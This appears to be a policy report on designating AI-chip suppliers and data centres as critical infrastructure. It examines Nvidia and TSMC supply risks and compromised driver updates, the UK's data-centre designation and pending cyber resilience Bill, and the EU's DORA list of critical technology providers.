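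Researchers depend on Nvidia more heavily than the market as a whole does. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's count of the chips named in open AI research, attributes about 91% of the 2026 mentions to Nvidia, compared with its 65% share of new computing power. A university laboratory with ten years of code written for CUDA may not be able to afford to rewrite it. Nvidia's market share therefore understates how hard it is for small users to switch to other chips and overstates it for the largest ones.

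President Trump said in July 2025 that he had considered breaking up Nvidia to increase competition, but dropped the idea after learning that rivals would take years to catch up, Sims reported. Matching Nvidia's best chips and software may well take years, but in an emergency customers would only need chips that were good enough, and other designers already supply about a third of new computing power.

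### TSMC, packaging and memory

Nvidia and its rivals buy their components from the same few manufacturers. An AI chip needs a logic die, which does the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data. TSMC makes the dies, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. TSMC then mounts the dies and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon, a step called advanced packaging.

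The tightest of these constraints has changed almost every year. Packaging was the main problem in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and memory became scarcer. By May 2026 all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and the shortage was likely to last through 2027. Memory's share of spending on AI chip components also rose, from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, Epoch AI found.

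Logic dies have been easier to obtain because phones and personal computers use them too. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. They could get more dies by outbidding phone makers. That will become harder as AI chips move to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process and use more of its capacity.

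The case for designating Nvidia also applies to its suppliers if AI chips cannot be finished without them and no other company can increase production. SK Hynix makes at least half of the high-bandwidth memory, and nearly all AI chips use TSMC's technology.

| Supplier that stops | Share of new computing power lost | Stock after six months, compared with normal | Stock after one year, compared with normal |
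|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 65% | 73% | 57% |
| SK Hynix | 50% | 79% | 67% |
| TSMC | 99% | 58% | 34% |

Losing TSMC would do far more damage than losing Nvidia, because the world's stock of AI computing power would almost stop growing. The difference is probably larger than the table shows, because rivals could use the components that Nvidia no longer bought if it failed. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on TSMC to make their chips, as do the makers of many phones and computers, so a TSMC failure would leave them all without their manufacturer at once.

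A US list of systemically important entities could do little about this. TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, and SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean. The United States could designate the American company Micron and the US factories of foreign companies. It could also designate Nvidia and ask it to report which suppliers it depends on. But it could not send inspectors to a packaging plant in Taiwan or order a Korean company to keep spare memory.

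The specialist software that chip designers use to lay out and test their circuits is a bottleneck mostly under US jurisdiction. The OECD reports that three firms, Cadence, Synopsys and Arm, have more than 60% of the market. Cadence and Synopsys are American. Losing their software would delay the next generation of chips from Nvidia and its rivals. But it would take even longer to cause harm than a halt at Nvidia, because factories could keep making chips from finished designs.

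### Tampering with drivers, firmware or designs

Nvidia writes the drivers and firmware for its chips and sends customers updates to both. A driver is the program a computer's operating system uses to control a processor, and firmware is lower-level software stored on the processor's circuit board. If attackers got into the systems where Nvidia prepares these updates, they could hide their own code in one. Nvidia would then digitally sign the update, so customers' computers would accept it as genuine. On any machine that installed it, the attackers could shut down the chips, corrupt their results or copy the models running on them.

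At worst, such an attack could reach most of the world's AI computing power, since Nvidia chips provide over 60% of it, according to Epoch AI. A halt in supply, by contrast, would leave those chips running. An accidental error in an update could also spread widely. In a similar case, AWS had to switch off one flawed program in all its regions after the Virginia outage.

Several things would limit the damage. Different generations of chips use different firmware, and careful operators test an update on a few machines before installing it on the rest. If the fault showed up quickly, most could go back to the previous version. Nvidia could also warn the owners of most AI computing power by contacting five companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But if one of those companies installed a bad update on all its machines at once,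 a large part of the world's AI computing could fail together.

Code that did nothing noticeable for months would be much harder to contain. By the time anyone found it, operators might have installed it on nearly every machine and overwritten their clean copies.

A flaw in the chip's design is harder still to fix, because nobody can change a circuit after manufacture. Nvidia could often work around such a flaw in software, though this might slow the chips. If it could not, it would have to replace them. At the end of 2025, customers had Nvidia chips equivalent to roughly 12 million H100s. Nvidia was supplying about 2.4 million H100-equivalents a quarter that autumn, so replacing them all at that rate would have taken about 15 months. One flaw would probably affect only one or two generations, but the newest generations do a large share of the computing.

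US officials and companies reached a similar view of these risks long before the AI boom. The *Information Technology Sector Risk Management Strategy* (2011), which government and industry experts wrote together, lists semiconductors among the products it covers. It rates a deliberately compromised product as unlikely but high in consequence. It rates a production failure as only medium in consequence, because suppliers had "significant capacity and redundancy margins" and could turn to one another in a shortage.

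That reasoning no longer holds for AI chips, because their memory makers have sold out and nearly all of their most advanced parts come from one foundry. The rating for a production failure is therefore probably too low. The rating for compromised products still seems right. To guard against compromised products, the experts recommended common standards, stricter purchasing rules and better ways to detect counterfeits, but they expected these measures to make a successful attack less likely, but not less harmful.

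### Nvidia under the US criteria

It would be hard to show that a halt in Nvidia's supply would cause the nationally significant and cascading harm that NSM-22 requires. The harm would be significant, since AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars expecting more chips, but it would mostly be lost growth. Services already running would continue, and the government would have months to respond. Falling share prices could spread the harm faster than the chip shortage itself, though investors can also lose money when a company that doesn't matter to infrastructure fails.

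A compromised driver fits the requirement better because it could spread from one company to thousands of others within days and disable services people already use. This risk also strengthens the argument that Nvidia controls infrastructure through its updates. However, Nvidia shares that control with data-centre operators, because customers decide when to install the updates.

Whether the harm would be national also depends on how much essential services rely on the affected chips. The lack of evidence about this weakens the case for designating any AI supplier.

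Officials could instead designate the companies that run the chips. A cloud provider can test every update before using it, including updates from AMD or a maker of network switches, so good practice by five large operators would protect most AI computing from any supplier's mistakes. That may be the better first step, but it would not be enough on its own, because only Nvidia can secure the systems in which it builds its updates. Operators can inspect another company's software only to a limited extent, and the smaller owners of the remaining 29% may not test it at all.

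The same reasoning would apply only weakly to AMD, because a flaw in its drivers could reach far fewer AI chips. Google's chips would not need a separate designation, because designating Google as a cloud provider would already cover them.

### Existing rules for chip firms

Among the US critical infrastructure sectors, Nvidia fits into IT, but the place of chip manufacturing is less certain. CISA's *Critical Manufacturing Sector* lists the core industries of that sector, from steel mills to makers of transformers and locomotives, but not chip factories. NIST, the federal standards agency, offers chipmakers voluntary guidance in its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Semiconductor Manufacturing*. The guidance concerns the manufacturing process, so it would be more useful to Intel or Micron than to a company that only designs chips.

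The draft rule on reporting cyber incidents would affect Nvidia more directly. The text, reproduced by REN-ISAC, a security network for universities, covers companies that maintain software with "direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources", which is a fair description of a driver. It also covers companies that knowingly supply IT hardware to the federal government. Nvidia would probably meet both criteria.

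The European Union regulates both manufacturers and products. Its NIS2 directive of 2022 lists computer and electronics manufacturing as a critical sector, and requires medium-sized and large manufacturers to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. The directive fits a company with a chip factory in Germany better than it fits Nvidia, which outsources its manufacturing.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 comes closer to addressing the problem of compromised drivers. It applies to hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever the seller is based, and treats a company as the manufacturer if it sells a product under its own name, even if another company made it. Manufacturers must fix security flaws during a product's support period, and must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting one. The reporting duties were due to start in September 2026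 and most of the others in December 2027. These duties apply to Nvidia whether or not it is systemically important, and a small designer of doorbell cameras has the same basic ones.

Taiwan treats the high-tech parks where chip companies work as critical infrastructure. *Cyber Security Defense of Critical Infrastructure*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, lists these parks as one of eight critical fields, alongside energy, water and banking. Organisations that Taiwan designates as providers in these fields must comply with its Cyber Security Management Act, which took effect in 2019. Since 2024, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), officials have first identified the critical fields, then the critical services within each, then the information systems those services need, and finally the providers. This resembles CISA's method of starting from functions, but designation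 in Taiwan brings legal duties.

The public does not know which chip organisations Taiwan has designated. Taiwan notifies providers in writing but keeps their names confidential, and officials would not disclose how many there were, Taipei Times (2022) reported. Local media had earlier suggested that the list might include the Hsinchu, Central Taiwan and Southern Taiwan science parks (Taipei Times (2021)). Designating a park's management rather than TSMC would make sense for protecting the power, water and networks that many factories share, but would not by itself cover the machines inside those factories.

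Beyond cybersecurity, Taiwan has drawn up a plan to shield its three main science parks from drone strikes and a blockade, according to DIGITIMES's *Taiwan unveils defense plan to shield major science parks*. In December 2023 it placed strict controls on 22 technologies, including advanced chip manufacturing and packaging (TrendForce, *Taiwan Lists 22 Critical Technologies to Face Strict Controls*, 2023). These measures suit a foundry, whose value is concentrated in a few places and in knowledge that rivals want. The United States has no equivalent site to defend for Nvidia, though it could protect Nvidia's designs as Taiwan protects its manufacturing methods.

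### Export controls, subsidies and stockpiles

The US government already has more power over Nvidia through export controls than designation would give it. It halted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, without any finding that Nvidia was critical. Export controls are meant to keep chips away from rivals and do little to keep Nvidia operating, but they can change who gets scarce components. In December 2024, the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, closing off a major market. By late 2025, US chip designers were using nearly all of the world's supply, according to Epoch AI.

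When Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, its board concluded that the move posed no national security risk, citing input from "senior levels of the United States government" (Mint, *Nvidia brings back Jensen Huang as CEO amid China ‘spy’ affair row*). Trump said the board had done "what we wanted them to do" (WSB Radio, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). The government therefore influenced the choice of Nvidia's leader without designating the company.

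Subsidies can address the dependence on Taiwan, which designation cannot do. A government can pay a company to build factories at home, and a second source of advanced chips would help every designer. But a leading factory takes years to build, and money may not be the main constraint, since large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines. Subsidies would therefore do more good by changing where companies build than by persuading them to build more.

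A stockpile would work faster but would be expensive. To fully offset a six-month halt at Nvidia, the world would need spare chips equal to about 48% of its current stock, which at the end of 2025 meant a reserve of about 9.5 million H100-equivalents. Based on Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B300 chip costs about $17,000 per H100-equivalent, so the reserve would have cost roughly $160 billion, excluding servers and buildings. It would also lose its value quickly. If the world's computing power tripled in the following year, the same reserve would make up only a third of the shortfall from another six-month halt.

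A reserve for essential users alone would be far cheaper, and the chips could stay in use. The government could sign contracts with cloud providers that gave hospitals, utilities and the armed forces priority access to existing chips during a shortage. It would first need to know the minimum amount of AI computing these users need.

None of these remedies would stop a compromised update. Purchasing rules could help, and CISA (2023) recommends using government procurement to make suppliers more open about what their products contain. One project is a standard "hardware bill of materials", a list of a product's components that buyers could check for counterfeit or suspect parts. Such a list would be less useful against malicious code in a genuine Nvidia driver. Designation could help more, because it would give Nvidia priority for intelligence agencies' warnings about foreign spies trying to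 get into its systems.

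## The United Kingdom: data centres as critical national infrastructure

The United Kingdom is ahead of the United States in deciding the status of data centres. In September 2024 it designated them critical national infrastructure, which offered operators government help and placed very few obligations on them. A Bill before Parliament would add security duties, reporting deadlines and large fines, but it had not become law by early December 2026.

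### The 2024 designation

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the designation on 12 September 2024. It was the first addition to the UK's list of critical sectors since 2015. He promised a team of officials to watch for threats to data centres, priority help from the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and coordination with the emergency services if something went wrong.

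Ministers designated data centres as a sector by announcement rather than legislation, so the designation created no regulator, security standard or duty to report incidents. Colocation providers did not have to follow the government's advice.

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 already set cyber security duties for cloud computing services, as well as for energy, transport, water and health. But data centres themselves remained outside cyber regulation, according to a law-firm briefing on Mondaq. If a cloud company rented space in a colocation building, the regulations covered its service but not its landlord.

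Critical national infrastructure status may soon have a legal consequence that the government did not announce in 2024. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* sets out a plan to ban ransom payments by the public sector and by providers of critical national infrastructure. If the ban covers every sector with that status, a colocation company could not pay hackers who locked its cooling controls, and its tenants would have to wait while it rebuilt the controls. The government expects criminals to lose interest in targets that cannot pay. That is plausible for gangs, but the ban would not deter a hostile state that wanted to cause disruption.

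### What the Bill would require

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill on 12 November 2025. It would make data-centre services "essential services" under the 2018 regulations. The definition includes the building, its electricity supply, cooling and physical security, and the equipment that houses and connects the computers. A foreign operator would have the same duties as a British one if it provided the service in the UK.

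The Bill would cover any data centre with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt (MW), the power its computers are designed to draw. The threshold rises to 10 MW for an "enterprise" site, which serves only its owner. In April 2025 the government estimated that these thresholds would cover 182 colocation sites run by 64 operators. It has also published impact assessments, but any estimate of compliance costs is provisional because the detailed security requirements do not exist yet.

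Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise the operators. Mondaq's briefing gives the main duties and penalties.

| Subject | Rule for data-centre operators |
|---|---|
| Registration | With Ofcom, within three months of the provisions taking effect |
| Security | "Appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks and keep the service going |
| First report of an incident | To Ofcom and the NCSC, within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
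| Full report | Within 72 hours |
| Notice to affected customers | As soon as reasonably practicable |
| Maximum fine, less serious failures | £10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Maximum fine, more serious failures | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

For the more serious failures, the maximum fine is a percentage of turnover once a company's turnover passes £425 million. A colocation group with worldwide turnover of £5 billion could be fined up to £200 million for a security failure at one British site. Operators would also pay for their own supervision, since the Bill lets regulators recover their full costs from the companies they oversee. These charges would be a greater burden for a small operator than for Equinix, unless the charging scheme took size into account.

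The reporting duty is wider than the one CISA has drafted in the United States, which covers only cyber incidents. The British duty also covers incidents that affect continuity of service, so a cooling failure like the one that halted trading at CME would probably count. Ofcom could learn from such a report but rarely use it to limit the damage. CyrusOne told its clients about the fault in Illinois at 4:19 a.m., and CME halted its markets that evening. A 24-hour deadline would have expired early the next morning, while the markets were still closed.

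Customers might have to wait even longer. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that providers would have to identify and inform affected customers after submitting the full report, which could come three days after they discover the problem. CME needed accurate information within hours to decide whether to use its backup site. A tenant that needed information that quickly would still have to rely on its contract with the landlord to get it.

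The Bill would also require reports of some near misses, because its definition of a data-centre incident includes events that "could have had" a significant impact. Baroness Neville-Jones tabled an amendment to remove those words, according to the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The amendment would reduce paperwork, but near-miss reports are some of the most useful a regulator can receive. If a backup chiller failed to start on a cool day, no customer would notice, but the same fault in a heatwave could shut down the data centre.

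Ministers would gain a power over data centres that no US agency has. The Secretary of State could direct a regulated operator to take specific steps against a national security risk, and the direction would override other legal and regulatory requirements. For example, a minister could order a colocation company to disconnect a maintenance system that foreign hackers had entered. Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed an AI "kill switch" amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or widely used AI systems in an emergency. The government resisted the amendment on the grounds that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

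### Progress through Parliament

The House of Commons passed the Bill on 16 June 2026, and the House of Lords examined it in committee in September, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page. In October the Lords defeated the government twice, voting for regular reviews of whether the law was working and for a register of foreign powers that threaten the UK's cyber security (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Neither defeat concerned the thresholds for data centres. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November. The Lords were due to take up the Bill again on 7 December, Business Quarter reports.

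The Bill would leave much of the regime to be settled after it became law. According to a second law-firm article on Mondaq, secondary legislation, guidance and codes of practice are expected to set the security requirements, the reporting thresholds and the definition of a critical supplier. Operators therefore know roughly how large a fine could be but not exactly what they would have to do to avoid one. The government must consult on the codes of practice, and Parliament must scrutinise them, so binding standards for data centres are unlikely until well after the Bill passes.

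More than two years have passed since Kyle's announcement. Supporters of a US data-centre sector often present designation as a first step towards enforceable standards, but the British experience suggests that those standards can be slow to follow even when a government wants them. Martin reports that the Bill has been in development for more than five years, so the designation may have done little to speed it up.

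The government also changed the Bill in the autumn to deal with AI. On 12 October it announced that it would explore better protection for hospitals and utilities against AI-related risks, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The resulting clause lets the government gather information when an incident follows a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. Jack Miller, chief technology officer of the security company HelmGuard, complains that companies often lack such oversight in the first place (Miller, in *Cyber security*). When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said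 he might have to write to her.

The clause would help officials investigate AI systems that misbehave, but it would do little for a hospital whose AI system had stopped working. Such outages are more relevant to deciding whether AI suppliers are critical. It is also unclear whether the Bill covers AI developers. Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to find out whether "relevant digital services", the category that includes cloud computing and search engines, extends to large language models and chatbots.

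According to Martin, a Lords committee on national resilience concluded in November that the Bill "would provide useful baseline requirements" but that "its scope is limited". The government has defended a narrow scope, telling Parliament, "We regulate only where we must," in a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief.

### Size as a measure of importance

A capacity threshold has practical advantages. An operator can read its rated load from the building's design, and investors can tell before construction whether a site will be regulated. Ofcom doesn't need to trace thousands of customers, and companies have little to argue about in court. The threshold also applies the same standard across the country. The US asset lists failed partly because states used different standards to decide what was important.

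One megawatt is a low threshold for AI. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 1 MW would run roughly 100 servers, or 800 chips. A British site of that size would have to register, even though losing it would not noticeably reduce a world supply equivalent to millions of H100s.

The threshold is low for ordinary data centres too. The government estimates that the UK will need 6 gigawatts (GW) of AI data-centre capacity by 2030, about three times its total data-centre capacity today, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). The current total is therefore about 2 GW, and a site at the 1 MW threshold provides about 0.05% of it. The British threshold covers most commercial colocation buildings, including the well-connected ones that the American Security Project's 100 MW threshold would exclude.

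Covering many small sites does limited harm if their duties are light. The Bill requires "proportionate" measures, so Ofcom could expect much less from a 1 MW site that stores old records than from a 50 MW site used by banks. However, every operator above the threshold would have to register, report incidents and help pay for Ofcom's work, whatever its customers do.

The sites the threshold misses are a bigger problem. A building where telephone companies and cloud providers connect their networks may need little power for computing, because most of the traffic only passes through it. With a load of 0.8 MW, it would fall outside the Bill even if half a region's internet traffic depended on it. A data centre that runs the booking system for several hospitals could also fall below the threshold.

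Baroness Kidron proposed a second way for these sites to qualify. Her amendment, tabled in August 2026, would cover a data centre of any size if Ofcom considered that an incident there would probably do significant harm to the economy or to everyday life in any part of the UK. Ofcom would have to pay particular attention to the site's customers and its connections with essential services. She tabled similar amendments for small digital and managed-service providers.

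Her test is closer to the purpose of designation than a megawatt threshold is, but Ofcom may find it hard to get the information it needs, because a colocation provider's tenant may itself be a cloud company with thousands of customers. Using both tests would reduce this difficulty, since Ofcom could apply the threshold automatically and investigate only the few small buildings where many networks meet.

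There is a reasonable case for the 10 MW threshold for enterprise sites. If a company's own data centre fails, the damage falls mainly on that company, and many of the most important owners, such as hospitals and electricity companies, already have cyber duties under the 2018 regulations. The threshold is less suitable for an AI developer that owns its building. At the same 10 kilowatts a server, a 9 MW site could run about 7,000 H100s and serve a chatbot to a great many people. The developer could argue that the computers serve only its own IT needs, since nobody else rents them. Ofcom would have to decide whether a service sold to the public still counts as the owner's own use.

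A threshold based on the size of individual sites cannot measure how easily other sites could take over. The Bill also does not create a higher tier for the few operators whose failure would have national consequences. The American list of systemically important entities is supposed to identify such operators. The Bill would not do so, although it would regulate data centres more strictly than US policy does.

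### Cooling contractors and Nvidia as critical suppliers

The Bill comes closest to singling out individual companies in its rules on "critical suppliers". A regulator could designate a firm that supplies goods or services to an operator of an essential service, a digital service provider or a managed service provider (a company that runs other organisations' IT). Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* explains that the power is meant for cases where an incident disrupting the supplier would probably do significant harm to the economy or everyday life, across the UK or in one part of it. Later regulations would set the supplier's duties.

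According to Mondaq's briefing on data centres, IBM's 2025 survey found that compromised vendors and supply chains caused 18% of data breaches among the UK organisations it studied, more than any other cause. Most of those breaches would not have threatened the country, so the figure is a stronger argument for checking suppliers than for designating many of them.

A contractor that maintains cooling equipment could meet the test fairly easily. Suppose it services the chillers at fifteen large data centres around London and can adjust them over the internet. Those data centres would be essential services, so the contractor would be supplying organisations that the Bill regulates. Hackers who got into its maintenance system could turn off the cooling at all fifteen sites at once, and the servers would overheat within hours or less. The effect on banks, shops and public services could well be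 significant, and the harm would need to affect only one part of the UK to meet the test.

A contractor that services one small building in person would probably fail the test, because other firms could do the same work and hackers would gain little by attacking it. A cooling firm is critical when it has access to many sites at once. Ofcom could identify such firms by asking operators which outside firms can control their equipment remotely.

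However, designation might not prevent an accident like the one at CME's data centre, which began with a mistake in routine maintenance. The British regime mainly covers network and information systems. CyrusOne's duty to manage risks would have been more relevant, because a regulator could have asked how the company trained everyone who worked on the cooling, including contractors.

How easily Nvidia could be designated depends on who buys its chips. In a colocation building, the tenants usually own the computers, so Nvidia supplies them and not the building's operator. Nvidia also sells many chips through server makers such as Dell, so it may not supply even the tenants directly. Designation would be easier through a cloud provider, which is a regulated digital service provider and runs Nvidia's drivers on its machines even if another company assembled them. The Information Commission,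 the data protection regulator that would also oversee cloud services, would then consider whether to designate Nvidia, instead of Ofcom.

As in the United States, a compromised driver would be a much stronger basis for designating Nvidia than a halt in its shipments. According to *Data And Cyber School*, suppliers will often be critical because attackers can use their systems to reach an essential or digital service, as they would with a compromised driver. The regulator would still need evidence that a significant part of British life depended on services running on the affected chips.

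The British test is nonetheless easier for a chip designer to meet than the one in NSM-22, because Nvidia would not have to own, operate or control any infrastructure. A British regulator would only have to show that Nvidia supplied a regulated company and that a failure would do enough harm, even if only in part of the country.

Enforcement is less certain. Nvidia is based in California, and the UK is a small part of its market, so it might negotiate over requirements that it thought other governments would copy. A British regulator could realistically require prompt warnings about intrusions and ask how Nvidia protects the systems that build its updates, but it would have far less chance of changing how Nvidia designs its chips.

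Lord Birt suggested a more direct approach. His amendments would bring "software or a digital platform" into the Bill and cover any company that "creates software for distribution". Nvidia writes the drivers and programming tools that its customers need, so it could have fallen within this definition without being found critical. So could thousands of other software companies, including makers of games and photo editors. The critical-supplier test is slower, but it excludes most of them.

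### Microsoft's objection to double regulation

For cloud companies, two parts of the Bill could apply to the same data centre. Microsoft's cloud service is already a regulated digital service, and a data centre that Microsoft owns and uses to run it could count as a separate essential service. According to the Mondaq briefing, Microsoft has asked the government to exclude data centres that exist only to support a regulated digital service. The government does not appear to have replied publicly.

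The concern is reasonable because one power failure could require Microsoft to report to Ofcom about the building and to the Information Commission about the cloud service, with two sets of deadlines and possibly two investigations. The regulators might also ask for different remedies. It is also unclear which size threshold would apply, because Microsoft owns all the computers in such a building but uses them to serve customers.

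A complete exclusion would create a worse gap. The largest AI sites often belong to cloud companies, so Ofcom could inspect a 2 MW colocation building while a cloud company's 200 MW site was outside its remit. The Information Commission's oversight of the cloud service would not necessarily fill the gap, because its experience is in data protection, whereas the risks to a building include cooling failures, floods and the loss of grid power. The Gulf strikes and the AWS outage in Virginia showed that a cloud service can fail because of its buildings or its software, so a regulator that examined only one would miss the risks from the other.

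The two regulators could share the work without exempting anyone. A single incident report could go to both, since the NCSC is already due to receive the notifications sent to each regulator. Ofcom could oversee power, cooling and physical security, and accept the Information Commission's findings on software. Langevin's 2022 amendment in the United States would have allowed reports to be shared in a similar way.

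Equinix would gain little from Microsoft's exclusion. It mainly rents space to customers, so it would deal mostly with Ofcom, though some of those customers would have duties of their own. Suppliers to financial firms could face another set of regulators as well. The European Union has dealt with this complication more fully.

### Planning and investment

There is little evidence that the 2024 designation changed where companies built data centres or how much they spent. On the day of the announcement, the government welcomed a proposed £3.75 billion data centre in Hertfordshire, but the developer had already submitted its plans. Companies have committed £45 billion to the sector since July 2024, according to Mondaq. That total includes the two months before the designation and covers a period when investment in AI computing grew rapidly around the world, so it is almost no help in judging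 the effect of British policy.

Electricity has mattered more, and Legal 500 calls it the UK's "binding constraint". In October 2026 Microsoft pulled out of a planned £2 billion AI data centre at Loughton in Essex, reportedly after the local network operator warned that enough power might not be available until the early to mid-2030s. Critical national infrastructure status had not given the project priority for a grid connection.

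The government tried to deal with this directly on 28 October 2026 by publishing the Data Centre Covenant. Data centres that it considers "strategic", and that meet tests on energy costs, communities, the environment, jobs and security, may get help with grid connections and, in exceptional cases, temporary on-site power. A committee chaired by the AI minister would help move these projects up the queue. But the government has not settled what "strategic" means, and Walter Kulvik of the law firm Simmons & Simmons doubts that the covenant will make much difference to the larger developers, because they already meet many of its expectations (ITPro's *Data Centre Covenant*).

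The covenant's security test goes further than the 2024 designation. Strategic sites would have to share information with the NCSC, exceed the basic cyber standards and provide secure computing for the health service and other public services. ITPro reports that data centres should also plan with their suppliers for foreseeable disruptions and join government exercises that test how to prioritise essential services. Officials in both Britain and the United States lack evidence on how long hospitals and other services can manage when computing is short, and these exercises could provide it.

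The covenant could therefore influence operators before the Bill does, because it offers the chance of an early grid connection, which they badly need. A developer that refuses to join an exercise might lose that chance, which could cost it far more than a fine. But this leverage works best on new sites. The operator of an established colocation building that already has power has much less reason to volunteer, even if more of the country depends on that building.

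The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026), which applies only to England, is open for consultation until 8 January 2027. National policy statements guide ministers' planning decisions on major projects. A final statement could set out how ministers should take the importance of data centres into account, which would make it easier to tell whether official status helps a developer win permission.

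## The European Union: colocation firms under financial-sector oversight

The European Union has named the individual technology companies whose failure would do the most damage to its financial sector, a step US policymakers have debated for the whole economy. On 18 November 2025, its financial regulators designated 19 critical third-party providers, including Equinix. Regulators oversee these suppliers directly because so many financial firms depend on them.

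### The companies on the list

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, sets rules on technology risk for banks, insurers, exchanges and other financial firms. It also gives regulators authority over the most important suppliers. Three EU bodies choose those suppliers together: the European Banking Authority (EBA) and its counterparts for insurance and for securities markets. The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) gives no reasons or scores. Sorted by main business, the 19 are:

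| Main business | Designated companies |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing | AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Colocation | Equinix, InterXion |
| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| IT services and software | Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, SAP, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, Fidelity National Information Services, LSEG Data and Risk |

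Equinix's closest rival, Digital Realty, is also on the list through InterXion, the European business it bought in 2020. CyrusOne, which owns the CME building and also runs data centres in Europe, is not on the list, and neither is Nvidia. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM all design some chips, but banks know them mainly as suppliers of computing and software.

The EU publishes its list, while the US government keeps its own confidential. A European bank can therefore check whether its colocation provider is under oversight, and outsiders can point out companies the regulators have missed. Attackers learn little from the published list because most of the names were easy to guess.

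### How regulators choose a critical provider

The EU uses information from customers to decide which companies to designate. Every financial firm under DORA must keep a register of its contracts for technology services and report it to its regulator each year, according to Mondaq's *ESMA Published Its Work Programme For 2027*. Langevin's 2022 amendment in the United States would have required similar information, but only from companies the government had already designated.

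The results depend on how well firms fill in their registers. Alliancy's *Un an après l'application effective de DORA*, a French account of the law's first year, reports that financial firms struggle to tell which services and suppliers to include. A supplier could therefore escape notice if its customers leave it out.

Regulators then apply numerical tests from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024). The tests count only services that support a financial firm's "critical or important functions", so a data centre that stores a bank's old marketing material would not count. A supplier must pass all of them:

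- In at least one category of financial firm, such as banks or insurers, it serves at least 10% of the firms, and those firms hold at least 10% of the category's assets.
- Its customers include one bank of global systemic importance, or three banks of systemic importance to the EU or one of its countries, or a single bank of the latter kind with an importance score above 3,000.
- Its customers also include one systemic exchange, clearing house, securities depository or trade repository, or three other systemic firms that are not banks.
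- In at least one category, 10% of all firms have no alternative supplier with enough capacity, or would find it highly difficult to move.

Companies that pass go on to a second stage, which relies on judgement. Regulators consider how badly an interruption would affect customers, whether those customers depend on one another, and whether the service is essential to their work. They also check whether suppliers rely on the same subcontractors. Regulators assess a corporate group as a whole, so Equinix could not have avoided designation by dividing its data centres among subsidiaries.

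The supplier can object before the decision is final. *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), published by the securities authority ESMA, explains that regulators notified each company they had assessed as critical and let it submit a reasoned statement. ESMA did not reveal how many companies objected or whether any succeeded.

Some suppliers are exempt, however important they are. According to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Guide on oversight activities* (2025), these include companies that operate in only one EU country and serve only financial firms active there. A colocation provider that hosted servers for most of Portugal's banks and had no business abroad would be exempt. The EU regime covers cross-border risks and leaves the rest to national authorities, much as NSM-22 excludes failures confined to one region.

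### The thresholds applied to an imaginary company

Suppose the EU had 4,000 banks with total assets of €40 trillion, and a colocation company housed critical systems for 480 of them. The company would pass the numerical tests with the following figures.

| Test | Threshold | The company's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of banks | 10% | 480 of 4,000, or 12% |
| Share of bank assets | 10% | €10 trillion of €40 trillion, or 25% |
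| Systemically important banks | One global bank is enough | Two global banks |
| Other systemic firms | One exchange is enough | One stock exchange |
| Banks that would find it highly difficult to move | 10% of all banks | 420 of 4,000, or 10.5% |

The last test is the hardest to pass because regulators calculate the share out of all banks in the EU, not just the company's customers. If 380 banks, or 79% of its customers, would find it highly difficult to move, the share would be 9.5%. The company would then fail the test unless at least 400 banks (10%) had no alternative supplier with enough capacity.

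A count of firms also gives small ones a lot of weight. A company that served only the 30 largest banks might house the systems behind half of all bank assets, but it would serve just 0.75% of banks and so would not qualify in that category. It could still qualify through a smaller category, since a single customer makes up 10% of a category with ten members.

Having one important tenant is not enough for a colocation firm to be designated. If a firm like CyrusOne housed a large European exchange, that tenant alone might be enough to meet the tests for reach and difficulty of switching providers. But the firm would fail the separate test for banks unless systemically important banks also used its buildings for critical functions. The criteria are better suited to identifying suppliers with many customers than a dependence like the one behind the CME halt.

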